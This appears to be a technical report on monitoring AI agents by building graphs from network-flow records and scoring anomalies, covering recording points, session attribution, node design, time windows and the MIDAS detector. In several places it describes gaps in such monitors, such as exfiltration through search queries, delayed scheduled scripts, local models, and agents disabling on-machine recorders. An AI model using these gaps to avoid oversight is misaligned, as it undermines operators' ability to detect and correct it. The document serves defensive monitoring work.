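# Unsupervised anomaly scoring of network-flow graphs for monitoring AI agents

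## Network flows, anomaly detection and AI agents

Network intrusion detection means watching the traffic on a computer network for signs of attack or misuse. One family of methods needs little more than a list of connections showing who contacted whom, when, and how much data passed. A program turns the list into a graph, fits a model of what the graph usually looks like, and scores each new connection by how poorly it matches the model. Researchers developed these methods for ordinary computers and servers. It is an open question whether they could also give early warning about AI agents (language models run in a loop in which they choose actions, call tools and read the results). The question became a practical one in 2026, when several agents reached outside systems that their operators had not meant them to touch.

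The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber security agencies, advises operators to run anomaly detection on their agents, using "rules or behavioural baselines", and to let it trigger alerts or pauses. Most of the behaviour it lists for monitoring is internal to the agent, such as prompts, tool calls, memory and reasoning. Network traffic lets operators observe the same work from outside the agent.

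### Flow records

Networks carry data in small units called packets. A flow is traditionally a run of packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. A port is a number that directs data to one program on a machine. Together, the five fields identify one direction of one connection, so a request and its reply count as two flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting flow data, also allows other definitions.

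A flow record is the summary of one flow, without its content. AWS's *Flow log record examples*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, has one whose middle seven fields read:

```
172.31.16.139 172.31.16.21 20641 22 6 20 4249
```

The machine at 172.31.16.139 contacts 172.31.16.21, from port 20641 to port 22. Port 22 is the standard port for SSH, the usual program for logging in to a machine remotely, and protocol 6 is TCP, the internet's standard method of reliable delivery. The flow carried 20 packets totaling 4,249 bytes. The full line also includes the format version, the customer's account, the network interface where the traffic was recorded, and start and end times one minute apart. It ends with ACCEPT, meaning the firewall rules let the traffic through, and OK, meaning the logging worked.

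The line does not show what happened during that login. An administrator restarting a web server and an intruder copying a password file could leave much the same record. Security teams accept this partly because they have little choice. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a survey (El Mahdaouy, Oualil et al., 2026), attributes the growing reliance on flow records to encryption, which hides packet contents from inspection, and to privacy rules and traffic volume.

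### Signatures, classifiers and anomalies

The oldest way to find an intrusion is to compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as a byte sequence from a piece of malware or the address of a server that criminals use. Signatures take little computation to check and are usually easy to explain, but they miss attacks that nobody has described yet.

A supervised classifier learns instead from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless traffic, and it can recognise attack variants that no signature covers. Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that labelling traffic is laborious and expensive, and that a model trained on known attack patterns has limited ability to detect new ones and needs frequent retraining.

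Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. It fits a model of usual traffic, called a normal profile, and gives each new observation an anomaly score that measures how far it departs from that profile. For the SSH login above, a signature system would check whether either address is on a blacklist, and a classifier would check whether the record resembles past SSH attacks. An anomaly detector would check whether this machine normally logs in to that one. A new kind of attack can still score high if it changes the traffic.

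The drawback of anomaly detection is that unusual traffic is not necessarily harmful. A new backup server, for example, is unusual on its first night. El Mahdaouy and colleagues attribute much of the field's difficulty to this gap between the features a detector can measure and the malicious activity it is supposed to find.

Many of these "unsupervised" detectors rely on benign-only training, which means someone must remove attacks from the data before the detector fits its normal profile. Guerra and colleagues used the labels of a public dataset to delete the attack flows before training. An operator with a live network has no such labels, and must either clean the data by other means or assume that no attacks occurred during the recording.

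### Why connections form a graph

A flow record can look harmless on its own but belong to a suspicious pattern. Suppose a machine that normally contacts two servers opens SSH connections to forty others in ten minutes, each with about twenty packets and 4,000 bytes. Each record is as ordinary as the example above, but together they look like lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine tries to spread to its neighbours.

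Other attacks leave evidence spread over time. In beaconing, infected machines make small, regular calls to a controller, and an attacker may steal data in portions over several days. Yet most learned detectors treat each flow as an independent sample, and El Mahdaouy and colleagues argue that this discards the structure that reveals a multi-stage attack.

A flow graph keeps that structure. Its nodes are the communicating parties and its edges are the flows between them. In Guerra and colleagues' version, each node is a host with its own address, and each edge points from source to destination and carries the packet count, byte count and other statistics from the flow record. The detector can then score a flow in context, including the other activity of the same two hosts. This helps only with attacks that change the pattern of connections. El Mahdaouy and colleagues conclude that the added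 context can improve detection, but that the size of the gain depends heavily on how strict the evaluation is.

### How an agent's work becomes traffic

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the language model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to a program or service, such as a shell command or a database query. If the model returns a tool call, the agent program carries it out, appends the result to the text so far, and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A session is everything one agent does on one assigned task, from prompt to final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user.

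Codex reaches its model through HTTP requests, the same kind that web browsers send. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as it usually does, every pass through the agent's loop crosses the network. Codex sends the whole conversation each time, so the requests grow until the program condenses the history. Flow records should therefore show repeated exchanges with one destination, with uploads growing as the session goes on.

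The network traffic from tools is less predictable. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks an agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports success, using four model calls and five tool calls. All five tool calls act on the local machine, so a network recorder would capture only the exchanges with the model provider, unless the tests themselves use the network.

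Even tools that use the internet can leave quite different traces. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a DeepSeek model. Bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step. During a web search, most of the traffic ran between the agent and the model's servers, because Claude Code hands the search over to them. A web fetch, which retrieves one named page, added a lookup of the site's address and a download from the site. So an outside website shows up as a new node in the flow graph when the agent fetches a page, but may not when it searches. Li and colleagues want to audit agents this way so that an organisation can learn something about the agents' behaviour without reading users' private content.

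Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives agents and tools a common interface. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that contains the agent is the host. The host creates a client for each server it uses, and each server offers tools or data, such as the files on a disk or a company database.

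A network monitor's view of tool calls depends heavily on where the server runs. If the server is a local process, the host starts it and exchanges messages with it through the process's input and output streams. These calls produce no network flow, though the server may then open connections of its own. If the server is remote, the client follows the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* rules and sends every message as a separate HTTP request to a single address. Several requests can share one connection, so ten tool calls may produce fewer than ten flows. Since the July 2026 version, each tool call also carries the tool's name in a header, for example "get_weather", where a gateway that handles the unencrypted request can read it. An ordinary flow record includes the server's address, the times and the sizes, but not that header.

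Tool calls and flows therefore match only loosely, and two different graphs can describe the same session. A flow graph is built from network data, while a tool-call graph requires the agent's own logs. The nodes of a tool-call graph are the agent's steps or tool calls, and its edges represent order, delegation or data passed on. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores tool-call graphs and compares the shift from checking single agent steps to checking whole workflows with intrusion detection's earlier shift from single packets to flows. The comparison is a good argument for looking at structure, but it isn't evidence that anomalies found in the agent's logs would also be detectable in the coarser network data.

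### The proposal in outline

An operator would record the flows of each machine or container running an agent, build a flow graph for each time window, and score the whole graph or its edges against a profile of normal traffic learned from earlier sessions. The highest-scoring graphs or edges would go for closer review to a person or to a content monitor, which reads the agent's prompts, tool arguments, outputs or reasoning. No published test of an unsupervised flow-graph detector on agent traffic appears to exist, so the case for the proposal rests on results from ordinary networks and on related work with agents.

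"Early warning" here means only a first signal that takes little compute, is available during a session or soon after, and helps the operator decide where to look first. Running content monitors on everything takes a lot of compute and exposes private material, whereas flow records are small and many networks already collect them.

An agent may get a high score only because it received a new kind of task, and flow records cannot show whether an unusual connection did any harm. A harmful agent can also get a low score, since leaking a secret to a site it uses every day may barely change the graph. Scoring does not block connections, because a flow record exists only after packets have passed, and the example line above covers a full minute. To stop a connection before it opens, an operator needs an egress rule, a fixed rule about which outside destinations a system may contact.

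The weakest part of the plan is probably its reliance on a definition of "normal" behavior. A mail server does the same few jobs every day. But according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents pursue underspecified objectives, and the flexibility that makes them useful also makes it hard to keep track of what they should be doing.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 sessions, of which 20 are harmful, and flags every session above some threshold. The counts here are invented.

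| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 16 of 116, or about 14%. About six out of seven alerts are therefore false alarms, despite the low false-positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is close to useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.8%, higher than this detector's 99.0%.

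All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on one. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful sessions score 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 2 and 1. The harmful session scores higher in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless session, so the AUROC is 0.83.

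PR-AUC is precision averaged over all levels of recall. In the same example, a threshold that flags only the first harmful session has a precision of 1. Lowering it to catch the second also flags the harmless session with the score of 6, so precision drops to two thirds. The average is 0.83, the same as the AUROC. If there were ten harmless sessions at each of the three scores instead of one, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but catching the second harmful session would mean flagging ten harmless ones, and the PR-AUC would fall to 0.58.

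PR-AUC thus depends on how common harmful cases are in the test data, and so does precision at any one threshold. In one of the datasets that Guerra and colleagues used, about 13% of the flows are attacks. On data with that mix, a detector with the recall and false-positive rate from the table would have a precision of about 92%, compared with 14% among the 10,000 sessions.

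## Recording an agent's traffic and building a graph from it

The example here is an invented company, with invented numbers, that runs three AI agents. An invoice agent reads suppliers' bills from a mailbox, checks them against purchase orders and schedules payments. It needs to connect to only six network destinations. A coding agent fixes bugs in the company's software. A web-research agent answers the sales team's questions by reading whatever sites look useful.

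Before the company can score anything, it has to choose where to record the traffic, work out which agent and session each flow came from, and decide what the nodes of its graph represent. A poor choice at any of these steps removes information that no scoring method can restore.

### Where to record

The nearest place to record an agent's traffic is its own machine, where the operating system tracks which program opened each connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program that searches Windows computers for unapproved agents. In the paper's tests, one home-made agent, a short Python script, left only two traces: a connection to a model provider and a command shell it had started. A recorder elsewhere on the network would have captured the connection but not the shell, and could not have distinguished the script from an approved application calling the same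 provider.

Recording on the agent's machine works best when it is continuous. Canale and Soulis's program takes periodic snapshots, and an agent that connected intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, records processes and connections as they start. It can also log each DNS query (a request to turn a site name into an address) with the process that made it. But a recorder on the machine can miss agents inside virtual machines or containers. It is also probably the easiest kind of recorder for an agent to disable, since both run on the same machine.

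A container isolates a program from the rest of the machine while sharing the machine's operating system. If each agent runs in its own container, a recorder on the container's virtual network interface captures all traffic entering or leaving, and every flow belongs to that agent. The records do not show which process inside the container opened a connection, or what programs inside it sent to each other.

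An outbound proxy is a server that makes outside connections on behalf of other machines. The client normally tells the proxy which site it wants, so the proxy's log has the site's name as well as an address. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code whose only route to the internet runs through a proxy outside the sandbox, which makes the proxy a natural place to record traffic. The log is still incomplete because, according to Anthropic's documentation, local tool servers and hooks (commands that an administrator or user attaches to certain events) run outside the sandbox and can reach any host the network allows.

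Without a sandbox, programs may ignore a proxy setting. In a guide for administrators of its desktop app, Anthropic warns that such a setting "is routing, not enforcement" and advises them to block direct connections at the firewall. The guide also describes how one agent's traffic can take several routes. In the app's Cowork sessions, which handle general office tasks, the app fetches web pages and applies the operating system's proxy rules to each request. A separate engine calls the model and sends all its traffic through one proxy, chosen to suit the model's address. An isolated shell runs commands such as software downloads, and on Linux it receives no proxy settings and connects directly. A company that recorded traffic only at its proxy could therefore log this agent's model calls and page fetches but miss a download made in the same minute.

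A tool gateway is a proxy for tool calls. If it handles them unencrypted, it can log the tool name and arguments of each call. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of interception at a boundary from logging built into the agent's own software. Interception needs no change to the agent, but it covers only the calls that cross the boundary.

For agents on rented machines, the cloud provider's flow logs often take the least work to collect, since the customer installs nothing. But AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists traffic that its logs never include, such as queries to Amazon's DNS server and traffic to the instance metadata address, from which programs on a machine can obtain temporary cloud credentials. A company that runs its own DNS server gets flow records of queries to it, but must keep that server's log to learn which names the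 agents looked up. AWS may also skip some records when it runs short of capacity.

The last recording point is the server that provides the tool. The company's accounting system can log each request, the account behind it and the result, even if the request came from an agent that nobody had registered. This log is probably the best record available for that one system. But it doesn't cover the agent's other destinations, and the company has no access to the logs of outside websites.

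### Agents and tools that leave no flow

Local file edits and local tool servers leave no flows, but the agent's calls to its model usually do. The exception is a model that runs on the user's own machine. Canale and Soulis point out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio serve models this way, through a local port and with no external traffic. An agent that used a local model and only local tools could therefore work without adding an edge to the company's flow graph.

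A company also can't fully record the traffic of an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud. GitHub's cloud coding agent edits files and runs tests in a remote development environment, so it leaves no trace on the employee's laptop. The company's network might carry the employee's browser traffic and, if the company hosts its own code, the agent's changes to that code. The agent's other flows exist only on the vendor's side.

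Vendors can fill part of this gap with session logs. Anthropic's cloud sessions of Claude Code can export a log of tool calls to a customer's collection server if the customer turns on the export and the environment's network rules let the session reach that server. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, settings on employees' own devices do not control the export. Such a log could provide the data for a tool-call graph, but it cannot replace flow records, because a single logged shell command may have opened any number of connections.

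Machines in a private network often reach the internet through a NAT gateway, which replaces their private addresses with its own. Even if the company records every flow beyond the gateway, it can't distinguish the invoice agent from the research agent by source address, because both have the gateway's address. It can avoid this problem by recording on the private side or logging both addresses. AWS offers a field for the original, packet-level source address, which customers can compare with the ordinary source field to identify the machine behind a gateway.

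AWS can also label the records directly. Since 2024, flow records for its container service can include service and cluster names (*Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) flow logs extends support*, 2024). Later fields add the customer's own tags, which AWS says removes the need to join the flow log with separate tag data. But the container fields work in only one of the container service's network modes. Tag values may also be missing or wrong for the first hour after a customer sets up the log, so an operator would do well to leave that hour out of the training data.

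### Web searches and web fetches

Li and colleagues' recordings showed that Claude Code's web searches appear as traffic to the model's servers, while its web fetches appear as traffic to the sites themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, a search needs no new firewall rule and is not restricted by the list of hosts the agent may contact, but a fetch normally starts on the user's device.

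Suppose the research agent searches for recent steel pipe prices. The search only adds data to the existing edge to the model provider. When the agent then fetches one of the results, the site becomes a new node. The next upload to the provider also grows, because the agent adds the page text to the conversation. The number of nodes therefore depends more on how many different sites the agent fetches from than on how many searches it runs.

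A detector that counts new destinations would therefore respond to fetches but miss searches. If the agent put confidential text into a search query, that text would leave the company on the busiest and most ordinary edge in the graph.

In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna tested Claude Code and found that a fetched site receives the request from the user's own public address. McCanna points out that a local fetch can also reach servers inside the user's network, which a fetch from Anthropic's infrastructure could not. This partly helps monitoring, because an agent that starts to probe internal servers through web fetches creates internal flows that the company can record.

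The contrast depends on configuration. An administrator of Anthropic's desktop app can replace the provider's search with a built-in search server that runs in the app. Searches then go from the user's device to a search company such as Brave or Tavily, which adds a new edge to the graph. The administrator can also send all fetches through their company's own tool server, so that dozens of websites become destinations of the tool server instead of the agent. In Claude Code sessions in the app, the agent checks with an Anthropic server before each fetch to see whether the site is on a blocklist. A fetch can therefore add an exchange with Anthropic even when another company hosts the model.

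Changing any of these settings can substantially alter the graph even if the agent's work stays the same. An operator who did not log the change would struggle to explain the resulting alarms.

### Matching flows to agents and sessions

The simplest way to know which session a flow belongs to is to keep the sessions separate. Linux can give a group of processes its own network namespace, with separate interfaces, addresses and routes. Li and colleagues ran each task in its own namespace and captured all packets going in and out, so they knew which task had produced each packet. This suits the invoice agent, whose sessions are short and self-contained, but is less complete for the coding agent. If that agent uses a shared build server to compile a program, the server's downloads happen outside the namespace, and their packets contain nothing that links them to the session.

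A second method is to give each session its own credentials for the proxy, which then records the session's identity in every line of its log. Some products may not support this. Anthropic's desktop app cannot prompt for a proxy password, and an administrator who sets a fixed proxy address cannot include a password in it. Anthropic suggests running a small forwarding proxy on the device that logs in to the main one, but this would normally identify the device and not the session. According to Anthropic's network guide, Claude Code can use a client certificate, a file that proves a program's identity to a server. Certificates would separate sessions only if the operator issued a new one for each session.

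Process tracing follows the agent's programs inside the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs in the kernel. *AgentSight* reads the agent's messages to the model at the point of encryption and monitors the system calls that open files and connections. It then matches the messages to the system calls using the record of which process started which, the timing and the arguments of each action.

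Matching connections to an agent by process ancestry or timing fails when the agent's action is delayed. Suppose an agent writes a script and has the system's scheduler run it an hour later, when the script opens a connection. By then the agent has exited. The scheduler was never one of the agent's child processes, and an hour is too long for a match by timing, so in the flow graph the connection appears unrelated to any agent.

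Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by labelling each exchange with the model and passing the label on. The label passes to any process the agent starts, to files that process writes, to any process that later opens those files, and to the connections this later process makes. In a test with a scheduled script like the one above, the label linked the later connection to the exchange that had produced the script. The tracing made Claude Code 4.5% to 8% slower on three tasks, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. However, Bao and colleagues tested the tracing on only two attacks and have not measured how often labels get lost or spread to unrelated processes.

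A less demanding approach is to align the traffic with the agent's own session log by time. Li and colleagues sorted the packets by arrival and cut the sequence wherever the log showed a new step. If a connection stayed open across two steps, they divided its packets between them. Flow records cannot be divided this way because they contain only totals, so the traffic of several tool calls may be inseparable in a record that covers a full minute. El Mahdaouy and colleagues warn that records from different sources have different clocks and sampling rates, and that even a small misalignment can lead a model to focus on the wrong evidence.

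Shared identifiers are more reliable than clocks. Claude Code's log can include identifiers for the session, the user's prompt and each tool call. With tracing on, Claude Code can also put a trace identifier in a header on its requests to the model and to remote tool servers, as Anthropic's monitoring guide explains. A tool server or gateway that reads this header can match a request to its trace. By default, Claude Code sends the header only when it connects directly to Anthropic's servers, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. Like the header with the tool's name, this header does not appear in flow records.

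For the example company, running one container per session and keeping the agents' own logs is probably the best trade-off. It needs no tracing inside the operating system. A clock error could still match a flow to the wrong tool call, but not to the wrong session. Work that outlives the container or moves to another machine would need separate treatment.

### What to log, and what the log exposes

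A single connection made by the research agent might produce the following entry once the company has joined its sources.

| Field | Invented value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 10:14:05 to 10:14:09 | flow record |
| Source | 10.0.3.17, port 50122 | flow record |
| Destination | 203.0.113.40, port 443 | flow record |
| Sent and received | 6,100 and 412,000 bytes | flow record |
| Site name | steelnews.example | DNS or proxy log |
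| Agent and version | web-research, 2.3 | agent's log |
| Session | R-208 | container name or agent's log |
| Tool call | web fetch, call 17 | agent's log |
| Account used at the destination | none | tool gateway |
| Permission | any public site | agent's configuration |

Some of these have standard names in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of logging, which defines fields for an agent's identifier, its version and the conversation a message belongs to. The version matters because an update can change an agent's traffic. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, count permissions as a separate type of information, which an agent's identity alone does not supply. A connection to an unfamiliar site is routine for an agent with permission to browse the web, but for the invoice agent it would be a reason to investigate.

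The first four rows can reveal sensitive information, even though they contain no content and flow records are often described as the private option. A list of the sites visited in one research session could show that the company is thinking about buying a competitor, or that an employee is reading about an illness. Traffic to an agent service can reveal information even when it is encrypted. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) considers an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the traffic and tries to infer from its patterns which agent a person is using, such as a medical one.

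Joining the flows to session logs exposes much more. When a user is signed in with a Claude account, Claude Code's exported events can include the user's email address. By default, the events record the length of prompts and replies but not their text, and they omit the arguments of tool calls. Anthropic provides separate settings for logging each kind of content, including one that logs the entire conversation with the model except its extended reasoning.

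By default, the log replaces the names of tools on user-configured servers with a generic label, so all such tools would appear as a single node in the graph. The setting that restores the names also adds command lines, file paths and web addresses to the log. An operator who wants only the names can filter out the rest at the collection server before storing anything. Replacing email addresses with random codes and storing the key elsewhere would also let analysts score the graph without knowing whose work it records.

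Some logs can't be traced to a person. If Claude Code signs in with a plain API key, its events include only installation and session identifiers. Its sessions in shared chat channels run under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation. This matters little for anomaly scoring, because the normal profile describes agents, not employees. It matters more after an alarm, when someone has to find out who gave the agent its task.

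### From flow records to a graph

Most flow-graph detectors start from a graph with IP addresses as nodes and flows as directed edges. Two hosts that exchange a thousand flows have a thousand parallel edges, so the detector can score each flow separately. An operator who only needs to know which pairs are unusual can merge the parallel edges and add up their counts. Other designs make each flow a node, so that a multi-step attack becomes a pattern among neighbouring flows.

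The graphs in published tests vary widely in size. Guerra and colleagues used two datasets, one with 44 hosts and about 2.4 million flows and one with over 200,000 hosts and about 20 million flows. Agent sessions are much smaller. In Li and colleagues' recordings, sessions averaged 89 two-way flows. The averages ranged from about 40 for programming and similar work to about 219 for operating interactive applications.

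The next table shows one hour of invented traffic at the example company. It merges all connections between an agent and a destination into one edge and gives the megabytes sent and received. To save space, the table groups the documentation sites and the researched websites, although each site has its own edge in the graph. It leaves out DNS lookups.

| Agent | Destination | Connections | Sent (MB) | Received (MB) |
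|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoice | Model provider | 40 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Invoice | Mail server | 40 | 0.2 | 18.0 |
| Invoice | Supplier register | 40 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Invoice | Accounting system | 80 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Invoice | Document store | 40 | 18.2 | 0.1 |
| Invoice | Payment service | 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coding | Model provider | 9 | 41.0 | 1.6 |
| Coding | Code repository | 14 | 2.3 | 36.0 |
| Coding | Package registry | 62 | 0.3 | 88.0 |
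| Coding | Build server | 5 | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| Coding | Issue tracker | 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 4 documentation sites | 7 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Research | Model provider | 6 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| Research | 57 websites | 71 | 0.6 | 94.0 |
| Research | Document store | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The invoice agent handled 40 invoices, each in its own session, and 12 of them led to a payment. The coding agent had three sessions and the research agent two. The graph has 74 edges between the three agents and 71 destinations. The research agent also ran several dozen searches, which appear only as part of its traffic with the model provider.

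The invoice agent's graph is a small star that should look much the same the next day. The coding agent's destinations are also mostly stable, but the amount of traffic depends on the bug it is fixing. The research agent's graph is a large star, and most of its destinations will probably have changed by the next day.

### Choosing the nodes

Suppose all three agents run on one server and reach everything through a proxy. In a graph of IP addresses, the table becomes a single edge from the server to the proxy, with 434 connections, 92.8 MB sent and 256.1 MB received. If the invoice agent made one payment to a criminal's account at a bank it had never used, that would raise the edge's count to 435 connections. The proxy's outgoing flows would include the new bank as one more destination among 72, but they wouldn't show which agent had contacted it.

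Using agents and destination names as nodes, as in the table, solves this. The new bank becomes the invoice agent's seventh destination, which is easy to notice after weeks in which the agent contacted exactly six. The operator needs the proxy's log or DNS data to get the names, and one of the attribution methods above to identify the agents.

An agent node still combines traffic from many sessions. If the invoice agent made one payment without checking the supplier register, its edge to the register would drop from 40 connections to 39, too small a change for a sensible detector to flag. In a graph with one node per session, that session would have an edge to the payment service and none to the register, a combination that no other session has. Using session nodes makes the graph bigger. The invoice agent's six edges become 212, because all 40 sessions contact five destinations and 12 also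 contact the payment service. Each session node is also new, so the detector can't learn what is normal for that particular node and has to compare the session with earlier ones of the same kind.

Tool nodes sit between a session and its destinations. They would show whether the coding agent reached the package registry through its usual installer or through an improvised script. Adding them requires process tracing or detailed agent logs, and makes the flow graph more like a tool-call graph.

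Using credentials as nodes lets the graph distinguish between accounts on the same domain. Many organisations share the address of a large cloud service and differ only in the account they use there. Anthropic warns that if such an address is on the list of permitted hosts, a command can use another account's credentials to send data outside the organisation. In a graph of only agents and domains, uploading a contract to the company's document store and uploading it to a stranger's account on the same service would be the same edge. With credentials as nodes, the stranger's account would stand out because it would have its own node.

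The graph can include account nodes only if the log records which account each request used, which usually requires a gateway that handles the credentials itself. A gateway outside the agent's sandbox can add the credentials to each request and log which ones it used. This also improves security, because credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, as Anthropic notes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The gateway would not add a credential that the agent found elsewhere, so it should also record requests that arrive with credentials already attached.

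A single graph can mix several of these node types. El Mahdaouy and colleagues describe such heterogeneous graphs as more expressive, but also list drawbacks: high memory use, rigid structure and a lack of common standards that makes results hard to compare. Plentiful kinds of data can also obscure rare ones, as hundreds of session nodes could obscure a handful of credentials in the example.

The example company should probably start with sessions and destination names as nodes, and record the agent, tool and credential as features when they are available. This keeps the graph small and preserves the differences that matter most for the invoice agent. There appears to be no published comparison of these designs on agent traffic, so this recommendation is based on judgement.

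### Time windows

Each graph covers a window of time. Shorter windows can give earlier warnings, but their graphs are less stable. If the invoice agent's 12 payments fall at random within the hour, about 35% of five-minute windows contain no payment. The edge to the payment service would keep appearing and disappearing, which a detector might treat as a change in the agent's behavior. With a one-hour window, the edge is almost always there, but a suspicious payment at 10:02 may not be scored until 11:00.

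Sliding windows reduce the delay. The company could rebuild the one-hour graph every five minutes, dropping the oldest flows and adding the latest. Some detectors use short sliding windows and add edges that link each window to the next. El Mahdaouy and colleagues mention one such design, PPT-GNN, which makes predictions in near real time. They also warn that a single graph that is continually extended grows without limit unless it is pruned. This would be a problem for the research agent, which adds dozens of new sites an hour.

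For agents, the session is another natural window. It suits the invoice agent, since each session handles one invoice and takes a minute or two. A coding session could last most of a day, starting with a burst of package downloads and continuing with hours of model calls. Splitting it into hourly graphs would put most of the downloads in one graph and very few in the others, even though the work was normal. Waiting for the session to end would avoid this but give no early warning. A compromise is to score the unfinished session at fixed points, say after every 20 tool calls, and compare it with earlier sessions at the same stage.

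Whatever the window, a flow's score should depend only on earlier traffic. El Mahdaouy and colleagues stress that graphs must preserve the order of flows, since a detector tested with knowledge of later connections will perform better in testing than it can in live use. The company would make this mistake if it marked a website as familiar at 10:00 because the research agent visited it again at 15:00.

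### Destinations that change address

Many websites sit behind a content-delivery network (CDN), a large set of shared servers that deliver pages from locations near the reader. A site on a CDN can change address from day to day, and one address can serve many unrelated sites. In a graph of IP addresses, the coding agent's package registry might therefore appear as a new node when its address changes, and a trade journal and a criminal's download page could share a node.

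Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules for finding agents that considered only the structure of processes and connections. Both rules flagged every test program that behaved like an agent but talked to a non-AI service. Their own program, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged none of them. They aimed to find agents, not to judge an agent's conduct, but a connection's structure is probably a poor guide to conduct too if the destination is unknown.

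An operator should record domain names at the time of the connection. When a provider used a shared CDN, Canale and Soulis could link an address to a name only while the name remained in the computer's DNS cache, a period of one to five minutes. An analyst who looks up a flow record the next day may not find a dependable name for it. An operator can recognise connections to a few services without DNS. Anthropic, for instance, publishes address ranges reserved for its API.

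Encryption is also making site names harder to collect from passing traffic. Until recently, a browser or agent usually sent the site's name unencrypted when it opened a secure connection, but a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides it. Unencrypted DNS queries may still reveal the name, but an outbound proxy that receives it from the client is likely to remain a usable source for longer.

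The operator must then decide how much of the name to keep. Full host names can split one service into many nodes, for example when a package registry spreads its downloads over dozens of numbered servers. Shortening every name to its main domain fixes that, but it merges unrelated customers of a hosting company into a single node. The example company could shorten names by default but store full names for a list of hosting and cloud services. This choice matters little for the invoice agent, because its six destinations can easily be listed by hand.

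## Learning normal connections and scoring departures from them

Once the example company has a graph of its agents' connections, it needs a method that turns the graph into scores. Detectors differ in how much timing information they keep. A static graph merges the whole training period, a discrete-time graph cuts it into snapshots, and a continuous-time graph keeps a timestamp on every edge (Larroche, 2026, *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*). According to Larroche, a very simple graph can lose the information that would reveal an attack, while a more detailed one takes more computation and adds noise, which leads to more false alarms.

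Detectors also differ in what counts as a departure. Some respond to the number of connections, some to the size and shape of the traffic, and some to who contacts whom. Misbehaviour by an agent could change any of these, so the choice of detector largely determines which kinds of misbehaviour can raise a score.

### Counting connections in a stream

*MIDAS* (Bhatia, Hooi and colleagues, 2019) scores connections by counting them. It reads a stream of edges, each with a source, a destination and a time, and time advances in steps of, say, a minute. For each source-destination pair, it keeps the total number of flows so far (s) and the number in the current step (a). The number of steps so far, including the current one, is t.

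If the pair's average rate has not changed, the current step should contain about s/t flows and the earlier steps should contain the rest. MIDAS measures the gap between these expected counts and the real ones with a chi-squared statistic. For the current step and for the past, it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the expected count. The sum of the two results simplifies to:

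```
score = (a − s/t)² · t² / (s · (t − 1))
```

Suppose the invoice agent opens five connections to the mail server in each of ten steps and 60 in the eleventh. Then s is 110 and t is 11, so the expected counts are 10 flows in the current step and 100 in the past steps. The actual counts are 60 and 50. Both differ from the expected count by 50, so the current step contributes 50²/10 = 250 and the past steps contribute 50²/100 = 25, for a score of 275. If the agent had made its usual five connections, the score would have been zero. MIDAS computes a new score for every flow, so a warning can come before the step ends. After the first 20 flows of the burst, the score is already 32.

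Bhatia and colleagues assume only that the average rate stays the same, and prove that a suitable cutoff keeps the probability of a false positive below a chosen level. But a larger task breaks that assumption. The coding agent might download three packages in most hours and 60 in the hour when it starts a new project, and MIDAS would score this like any other burst. *Bayesian anomaly detection methods for social networks* (2010) describes a related approach that fits a probability distribution to each pair's counts and calculates how unlikely a new count is. If the distribution is suitable, a pair whose counts have varied widely would need a bigger jump to get the same score.

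Storing an exact count for every pair would take more memory as new pairs appeared. MIDAS instead uses count-min sketches, fixed-size tables in which several pairs can share a counter. A sketch may overestimate a count but never underestimates it. The sketches need no list of hosts in advance, so MIDAS can score a destination the first time it appears.

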